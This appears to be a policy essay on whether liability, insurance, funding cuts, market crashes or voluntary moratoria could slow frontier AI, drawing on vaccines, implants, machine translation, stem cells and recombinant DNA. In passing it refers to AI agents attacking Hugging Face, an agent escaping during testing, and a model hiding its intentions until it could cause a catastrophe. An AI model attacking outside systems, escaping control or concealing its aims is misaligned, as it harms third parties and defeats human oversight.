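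The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that a vaccine dose that cost Lederle 20 cents sold for $2.80. A company representative said liability accounted for 30 to 40 percent of sales, or four to six times the cost of the dose. The price peaked at $11.40 in 1986. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunized with the DTP and polio vaccines.

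In 1986 Congress set up a compensation program for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose, and ended manufacturers' liability for unavoidable side effects. Pink Sheet later reported that Lederle had cut its price to $5.41 a dose and attributed the cut to the fall in lawsuits. Including the $4.56 tax, however, buyers were paying only 13 percent less than at the peak. Predictable liability costs may have mattered to manufacturers as much as lower ones.

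The law did less for new vaccines. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry*, compared vaccines it covered with others from 1980 to 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose, but the number of clinical trials responded clearly only to a different policy, under which Medicare paid for older people's vaccinations. Lawsuits had driven companies to stop making existing vaccines. If lawsuits had also been holding back research, protecting companies from them should have revived it, unless companies doubted that the protection would last.

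### Medical implants

The implant case is better evidence about how liability affects invention, and the effect came through a supplier. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons liked the implants until many began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total from it. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

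DuPont and other large companies stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Sales to implant makers were a tiny fraction of the suppliers' revenue, so ending them cost almost nothing.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the center of the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. A general loss of faith in implants might have caused the drop, so they also compared American inventors with foreign ones, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patenting by Americans fell significantly more. The suppliers' own patenting on polymers did not measurably change, even at DuPont. In 1998 Congress exempted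 suppliers who took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Polymer suppliers were a chokepoint for implants, and lawsuits led them to stop supplying implant makers even though the plaintiffs lost in court. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could naturally arise in AI and robotics, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small companies that might go bankrupt. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI because DuPont lost little by giving up implants, whereas the companies that design advanced AI chips would be giving up their main business.

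### When lawsuits increase research

Liability can also lead companies to do more research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that manufacturers introduced more new products as their expected liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, and fewer when those costs were very high. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, which would take a company from 4 percent of sales to 4.6 percent. This is probably because safer designs require research and reduce the damages companies pay. The data cover large American firms in the 1980s, and the method cannot rule out that firms with risky new products did more research and also paid more for insurance.

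This finding is a problem for anyone trying to slow AI. Moderate liability might push developers to make models more reliable, and a more reliable model is usually more capable as well. That would make products safer, but it would not slow AI development.

Lawsuits also seem to delay products more than research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the kind in dispute. Its other products were unaffected, applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

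Approval rules can weaken the pressure that liability puts on developers. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that passing the FDA's strictest review protects a medical device's maker from many lawsuits under state law, and Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices then fell. Amodei's proposed AI law would avoid this by keeping developers liable for carelessness.

### Harm too large to pay for

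Liability has a more basic weakness when the possible harm is enormous. A company that could not pay for all the damage it might cause is called judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to worry about the part it could not pay. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and each year its AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million a year. It would refuse to spend $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though that would save the public $2 billion a year on average.

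The gap widens as the possible disaster grows:

| Damage if the disaster happens | Expected damage per year | Most the company can expect to lose per year | Share the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $500 million | 25% |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $500 million | 2.5% |

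Liability for an AI disaster can deter developers only if courts still work afterward and somebody is alive to sue. A company that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins the race also has less to lose from a lawsuit. Light-aircraft and vaccine companies, by contrast, faced many separate claims, each small enough to collect.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses, cases where an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. In addition to compensation for the actual harm, the developer would pay an amount that reflects the larger risk it took. It would therefore pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money.

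In the example above, liability fails to cover $1.5 billion of expected damage a year. Suppose the same flaw has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a near miss. If the court adds $15 billion in punitive damages whenever that happens, the company's expected cost rises by $1.5 billion a year, which closes the gap. The award has to be larger if near misses are rarer. It would be $300 billion if the chance were 1 in 200 a year, and would exceed the company's value if the chance were below about 1 in 330. The proposal therefore works only for disasters that usually give some warning, and a model that hid its intentions until it could succeed might give none.

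A court would also have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates would surely come up at trial, with the two sides' expert witnesses differing by orders of magnitude. American law limits punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said they should seldom reach ten times the actual damages. A near miss that did $1 million in harm would then usually justify less than $10 million in punitive damages. Judges may consider harm that could have occurred, which could support Weil's argument, but the Court later barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case.

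The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind. The attack did little damage, so an ordinary award would be small, but few incidents so far would give a court a better reason to make a developer pay for the risk it created rather than the loss it caused.

### The lawsuits against AI companies

Most suits over harm from AI concern conversations with consumers. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his exchanges with ChatGPT. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and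 violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

The remedies in such cases are mostly changes to the product. Within weeks of the Raine family's suit, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT. Age checks, warnings and better responses to users in distress cost money, but a company can add them without postponing its next training run.

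Damages would have to be very large to slow a frontier developer. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That payment would have put most of the companies in the earlier cases out of business. But Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors, so it could absorb the settlement as another cost of training, and it went on to develop its systems faster.

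Smaller companies are much easier to hurt. Character.AI, which ran an AI companion service, was once worth more than $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported its collapse in October. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Lawsuits were probably not its only problem, but the sale shows how little money may be left for anyone who wins damages, and that a product can outlast the company sued over it.

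Character.AI wasn't building frontier models by then either. In 2024, when Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, Character.AI said it would rely more on models made by others. One family's suit also named Google, and in 2025 a federal judge let the family proceed with the claim that Google had supplied a component of the service. DuPont's trouble began the same way, with plaintiffs pursuing a small manufacturer's rich supplier. If courts regularly held model developers responsible for what other companies built with their models, developers might restrict who could use them. This would slow deployment, but developers could keep using the models themselves.

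### New liability rules

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when even the developer cannot explain why a model acted as it did. A rule about unintended actions could also cover an agent that escaped during testing, before anyone had bought the model. That makes it the liability proposal most relevant to development, though a developer would still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

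Europe has moved the other way on rules written specifically for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. But under a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, manufacturers of software, including AI, can be liable without proof of fault. The directive covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for a company in Hugging Face's position. Like most of the American lawsuits, it concerns products that people use.

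### What insurers will not cover

Insurers could act as private regulators by charging careful developers less. They could also slow the whole industry by refusing to cover it, as they refused to cover some makers of risky products in the 1980s. Both effects depend on developers needing insurance.

So far insurers have mainly tried to limit their own exposure to AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes claims over generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. One fear is that many customers will rely on the same model. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that an insurer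 can survive a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure that causes 10,000 losses at once.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital or bank that cannot insure an AI agent may wait before adopting it, or demand that the supplier promise to cover any loss. Developers lose sales as a result, which affects their budgets but influences what they train only slowly and indirectly.

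In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to settle claims, because insurers would not offer enough cover. Some aircraft manufacturers also insured themselves, but they had to recover the money from a shrinking number of customers. Frontier developers can raise it from investors who expect enormous profits, so an insurer's refusal does not stop them. But a law requiring cover before a large training run would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the policy. If lawmakers set the required sum low enough for insurers to accept, it would leave out the catastrophes that most need covering.

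To tell whether liability and insurance costs affect frontier training, researchers would need to know whether a developer had cancelled, postponed or redesigned a training run because of a ruling or an uninsurable risk, and how much of its budget went to claims. Court records and product announcements cannot show this. The implant case suggests that researchers should also watch suppliers, for instance to see whether cloud companies begin to demand proof of insurance before renting out large clusters of chips. A verdict for a third party harmed by an unreleased model would be a better test than another settlement over a chatbot, because the developer could not avoid the next such claim just by changing the product it sells.

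## Can a field that runs on private money be slowed by withdrawing funds?

A funder can withhold money before work begins, whereas a lawsuit takes money from a developer after something has gone wrong. A government that pays for research can usually withhold its funding without a new law. How much a field slows depends on who else will pay and how fast people and equipment disperse. A budget cut works best when there is a single owner and no income before completion, two of the conditions that Maas linked to restraint. If a research team breaks up, a later funder has to rebuild it, so a brief cut can cause a long delay.

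### Machine translation after 1966

From the mid-1950s, US agencies paid researchers to make computers translate Russian. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* puts the total at $19.8 million by 1965, all of it from the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the agencies spent closer to $12–13 million on translation research in the United States, because the $19.8 million includes related work and probably a lot of computer equipment.

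In 1964 the three agencies set up an advisory committee, known as ALPAC. Its 1966 report covered only the government's need for translations from Russian, and the committee found no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. People still had to correct the machine output, and machine-translated documents took 109 days at one Air Force center, compared with 65 days or more from outside contractors. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended better tools for human translators, and its chairman asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the broader study of language using computers.

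*A Survey of Machine Translation* (Slocum, 1985) reports that only three government-funded translation projects remained in the United States by 1973, and none by late 1975. Funding for computational linguistics also fell, although the committee had wanted it to rise. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

But some sponsors had begun to leave before the report. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, said that the agencies had been cutting their funds for four or five years. The National Academies' figures only partly support this. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $600,000 in 1963, then jumped to $2 million for one year. The CIA's last grant to Georgetown University, home of the best-known project, ran out in March 1963. Meanwhile the NSF's grants more than doubled, from about $650,000 in 1961 to about $1.5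 million in 1964. ALPAC probably did the most damage by discouraging the NSF, the one funder whose support was still growing.

The report clearly set American research back relative to research abroad, but there is only weak evidence that it caused a long worldwide delay in good machine translation. Troike (1976) called the funding cut timely because existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could do. Governments in Europe and Japan kept funding research, but it didn't produce good general translation in the 1970s either. The approach that eventually worked was to learn from huge collections of translated text, which IBM researchers took up only in the late 1980s.

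Use of machine translation hardly stopped. Government agencies kept running the systems ALPAC had criticized, because nothing else gave them Russian material as quickly. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded a company, and the Air Force adopted its SYSTRAN system in 1970. By 1984 machines were translating about half a million pages a year, and industrial firms had started to pay for research themselves.

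### British AI after 1973

British AI researchers depended even more heavily on one funder. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes the Science Research Council as the main source of money for British university science. In 1971 its head asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to review AI. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review. In his 1973 report, he approved of factory automation and computer models of the brain, but was scathing about the work meant to connect them, such as building general-purpose robots.

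Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, blames the report for a decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics. For most of that time, he led Edinburgh's AI department, the center of the field in Britain. He also describes bitter quarrels there before the report. One of the department's three leading scientists resigned in 1970, and Howe says the council commissioned Lighthill because it had heard about the discord. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archive papers to show that the council gave the supposedly independent review a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. These doubts existed before Lighthill's report, though it may have hardened them.

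Howe gives staff numbers instead of budgets. Edinburgh's AI department had only 4 academic staff in 1983, when the government launched the Alvey Programme, a large investment in information technology that soon raised the number to 15. Before Alvey, the small department had still developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, and fear of that project was a main reason for Alvey. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the reorganization after his report had helped Edinburgh to flourish, though he was not a neutral judge.

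### Stem cells and the search for other money

The best-measured funding limit is the one on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtained them by destroying embryos, which many Americans thought was wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could fund research only on stem cell lines (self-renewing colonies of cells) that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with other money, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the government paid for.

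In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern counted papers that cited important earlier ones, and compared American output after 2001 with the level they would otherwise have expected. Scientists in other countries are a natural comparison group because Bush's policy did not bind them. American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The comparison may exaggerate the effect if other countries increased their support in response.

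Furman and colleagues note in an earlier draft that the policy enabled the first federal funding for this research, though ITIF (2012), a US think tank, called it a ban on federal funding. American scientists fell behind even though the government was giving them more money than before, presumably because there were few old lines and the rules made many laboratories wary.

Most of the shortfall came in the first two years. Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners led the recovery after 2003. Private donors helped pay for 17 new lines at Harvard, which gave them to other scientists. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, but lawsuits held up most of it until 2007, so the money cannot explain how the recovery began. President Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

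The source of replacement money affects what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023) studies academics whose narrow fields had temporary federal cuts of at least 40 percent. Private money made up part of the loss. The academics published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. Cutting public money can therefore move research into private hands, where outsiders see less of it.

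### Dangerous viruses

Governments have also limited funding to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading among mammals. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, told about 20 existing projects to stop, then exempted some of them. The White House could only ask privately funded scientists to join the pause, much as the biologists who halted some genetic experiments in 1974 had relied on their colleagues to cooperate voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals before funding them.

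Work without federal money could still escape review. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. When critics asked why no federal agency had cleared the experiment, the university said it had not needed clearance because it had paid for the work itself.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 tries to close some of these gaps. It ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for all its life-science research for up to five years. This gives the government leverage over privately funded experiments if the institution needs federal money for other work. The order also told officials to plan how to govern research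 without federal funding, and to propose new laws if they lacked the power.

### Who pays for AI

No frontier AI company depends on federal research money in this way. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2024 put AI research spending by US civilian agencies at about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast combined capital spending of about $490 billion to $520 billion for the year. Some of that is for warehouses and ordinary computing. But even if federal spending on AI research, including military work, has since grown to $10 billion, it would equal about 2 percent of the three companies' planned spending.

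Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Many of these commitments run for years, so the total isn't comparable with a year's budget. Spread evenly over ten years, it would still be about $52 billion a year, almost 30 times the *AI Index* figure.

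| Field | Who paid | Distance from profit | People and equipment after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Three federal agencies | Long for good translation, short for rough output | Most projects closed, and a few researchers started companies |
| British AI, 1973 | Mainly one research council | Long | A small group carried on at Edinburgh |
| US stem cell research, 2001 | Federal agencies, companies, donors and later states | Long | Elite laboratories found other money or foreign partners |
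| Frontier AI, 2026 | Investors, lenders, suppliers and customers | Companies already sell their models | Rivals could hire the staff and use the chips |

Cutting federal AI grants would mostly hurt universities. They train many of the researchers companies hire, so frontier AI development might slow a little after several years. But universities also do safety research that companies do not control, and the cuts would hurt that research sooner.

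### Lenders, shareholders and customers

Private funders could in principle do what the research agencies did. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that they won't, because the capital behind AI "bets on speed". Companies cannot undo what they have already built, and investors have valued what is still to come on the assumption that it will arrive quickly. Long contracts add to the pressure, because a company that owes $50 billion a year for computing power has to sell enough to pay for it, even if it would prefer to wait. The contracts also make the company fragile, since it may be unable to pay if its sales stop growing or investors lose confidence.

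Lenders have become more important as data centers have come to cost more than companies want to pay from their own cash. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion venture to build a data center in Louisiana, largely with borrowed money. Lenders mainly care about being repaid, so they have little reason to refuse a loan because a model might harm strangers, unless that harm could lead to a ban or a ruinous lawsuit. The prospect of regulation could therefore slow AI before any rule took effect, by making loans more expensive. The effect may be small, though, since an extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion is $270 million a year. Local opposition to data centers can also worry lenders by delaying the income they are counting on.

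Suppliers are often investors as well. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. A supplier that pulled out could deprive a developer of both money and chips but, unlike DuPont, it would lose a large customer.

Shareholders can punish a company for spending too much, but the founder may be able to ignore them. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day after it forecast another year of heavy spending, some of it on virtual reality. Mark Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs and reduced the company's investment plans. But he controls most of the votes, and the virtual reality division went on to lose $16.1 billion in 2023, up from $13.7 billion the year before. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market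 value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend far more than in 2024.

Anthropic's planned stock market listing would give its investors regular financial reports and an easy way to sell, but not necessarily a reason to prefer caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues want funders as well as developers to say publicly who can stop a dangerous system. In their view, an adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a description of a stop that somebody has used or tested. A lender or a large pension fund could ask for such an answer before providing money. The proposal would not slow anyone by itself, but if several large funders insisted on it, a developer would find it harder to get the same money elsewhere on easier terms.

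Government customers are a small part of the market. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. The dispute went to court, and Anthropic kept raising money and signing compute agreements. An order that also made every government contractor stop using a company's products would affect much more of the market, because many contractors buy AI.

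Subsidies most resemble the old research grants because governments can attach conditions to them. Chipmakers that took money under the 2022 CHIPS Act had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. A state could similarly give data centers a tax break only if their tenants followed safety rules. But a developer that disliked the rules could build elsewhere. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90 percent of the data center investment receiving the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. If the state had withdrawn the exemption, much of that investment would probably have gone to other states.

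### What a crash would do

A market crash could withdraw more money from AI than any government could, without anyone intending it. The effect on capabilities would depend on whether the surviving developers also had to stop buying chips.

Suppose a developer normally triples its computing power each year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, the low end of Barnett's range. Together these gains equal a ninefold increase in compute. If a crash stops all chip purchases for a year but research on algorithms continues, the gain is only threefold. That would normally take six months, so the developer is delayed by the other six. If algorithms instead cut the compute needed by a factor of 60 each year, Barnett's high estimate, the delay is about two and a half months. The delay would be longer if researchers had too few chips to test their ideas, or if the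 company also laid them off.

Bankruptcies could even help the leader. If two of three equally large developers went bankrupt and the third took over their chips, it would triple its computing power at once. In the example above, that equals a year of normal purchases. It might not be able to use all the chips for one training run, because they would be in different places and some would be serving customers, but it could run many more experiments.

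Global Crossing, one of the companies that built the internet's long-distance cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 after spending billions on a worldwide fiber network. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, and the cables kept carrying traffic. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but internet users got cheap capacity. AI developers might benefit less from leftover equipment after a long slump, because fiber can stay useful for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years.

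A crash would also hurt some developers more than others. Google and Meta can pay for research out of advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI rely much more on outside investors, and a startup with no product might close within months. A crash confined to American markets might barely affect Chinese developers with state support, so it could narrow the US lead without much effect on the frontier.

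Chip orders would be an early sign of which kind of slowdown was under way, particularly the richest developers' orders for chips not yet in production. Researchers would learn little from counting the surviving companies. The cost of renting existing chips would help them interpret the orders. If rents fell while the survivors' largest training runs kept growing, the chips would just be moving to different users. If rents fell and many chips stood idle, developers would be doing less work. Researchers would also need to know how much compute each survivor used for research, because a company short of cash might cut experiments to protect sales, or do the reverse in the hope of winning the market when investors returned.

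## Can researchers and companies hold back by agreement?

Researchers usually resist when a funder withdraws their funding, but they have occasionally chosen to stop. A voluntary halt needs no law, so it can begin within weeks, and the people who design it understand the work. But anyone who disagrees can carry on, and may make the discovery or win the customers that the others gave up.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

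In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to warn him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easy way to splice foreign DNA into bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do experiments like the one Berg had put off.

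In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers could not punish anyone for ignoring the request, but they led the field and were giving up experiments of their own. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

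About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and replaced the halt with levels of containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The least risky experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed sealed rooms with filtered air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

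In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into federal guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH grants. Companies did not depend on those grants, so the NIH could only ask them to comply.

The guidelines did slow some work. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and started again. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the strictest precautions by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. Its bacteria were making human insulin by the end of 1978, and the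 FDA approved the product in 1982. The rules probably delayed the first big medical application only a little, though they helped determine who produced it first.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By 1982, most experiments no longer needed special permission. Experience and tests had both been reassuring. In one test, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. The moratorium had lasted seven months, or nearly two years for American researchers who waited for the federal guidelines. Scientists had agreed to a short delay with a clear way to resume work, which is much easier to accept than an indefinite halt.

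### Four other attempts

Physicists had tried something similar in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and asked colleagues not to publish on whether splitting atoms release enough neutrons to start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and published two papers on the subject by late April. Szilard and Fermi then published too. Within days of the second French paper, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

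Secrecy worked better in 1940, after Germany had invaded France. American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, and authors let it hold back their work, in some cases until 1946. Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians dispute how much this error mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, took this as a sign that they were building a bomb, and warned Stalin.

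Many climate scientists avoided studying geoengineering, without any formal agreement, because they thought the research would weaken support for cutting emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research into cooling the planet with sulfur particles. Some colleagues had tried to stop its publication, but research on the subject grew quickly after it appeared. Korzekwa concludes from this episode that one prestigious scientist can redirect a small field.

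Rules against editing human embryos have survived one major violation. At a 2015 summit, the organizers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on such pregnancies, though not on laboratory research. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody publicly confirmed a case by another team. But companies have begun to show interest, and in 2025 the startup Preventive announced about $30 million for research on embryo editing.

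The newest case is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a "handedness", like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and few natural predators could digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science* and asked researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to pay for it. Some of the signers had been working toward mirror cells. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away, so almost nobody had to abandon a project close to success. Most researchers want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. They disagree more about intermediate steps, such as a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins.

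### Four conditions

Restraint seems easiest when a field is small, its members share a funder, the work promises little profit, and everyone can tell which experiments are off limits.

| Case | Size of the field | Shared funder | Profit in view | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small | NIH for many American laboratories | Little until about 1976 | Named experiments | Halt held until rules replaced it |
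| Uranium research, 1939 | A few leading laboratories | None | Little | Publishing neutron results | Failed within months |
| Geoengineering before 2006 | Very small | Mostly public agencies | None | Vague | Held until one scientist broke it |
| Edited embryos | Many capable laboratories | No, but many governments refuse funds | Some | Starting a pregnancy | One famous violation |
| Mirror bacteria | Very small | Few funders | Little | A living mirror cell, with earlier steps disputed | Not yet seriously tested |
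| Frontier AI, 2026 | Thousands of researchers at a few companies | None | Enormous | None agreed | No shared limit |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. But the uranium case shows that a small field and a clear line may not be enough for an agreement to hold. Joliot-Curie was close to a discovery and had little reason to think everyone else would stay quiet, so he held out, and that ended the agreement. As in Grace's game, each scientist will hold back only if confident that the others will.

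AI does better on the first condition than it seems to. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but only a few people decide when to start a large training run. AI does worse on the profit condition. In September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

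### From an outsiders' letter to an insiders' letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI developer to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed and launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter took the same form as the 1974 moratorium but lacked its main advantage, because few signers could stop a frontier training run by giving up their own work.

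The letter of July 28, 2026 came from people much closer to those runs. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the 1,134 signers worked for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that two of them were the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Stan also lists Amodei as a signer. DW11 (2026) wrote in *DW11's Shortform*, when the count was just over 1,000, that no chief executive had signed, so Amodei may have added his name later.

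The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and none of them promised to stop any of their own work. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, had postponed their own experiments when they asked for government guidelines.

AI employees have power if they choose to use it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. But they were defending their company's leadership and the value of their shares. Employees who demanded a slower pace might reduce their own wealth.

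Amodei describes a gentler form of pressure through hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Such pressure could plausibly spread a safety test or a publication policy, which rivals can easily copy. It is less likely to persuade companies to slow down, because many ambitious researchers want to work where progress is fastest.

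### Agreement on September 12, and a lawsuit

On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed with him the same day. Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favorably.

Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would give subscribers less for their money.

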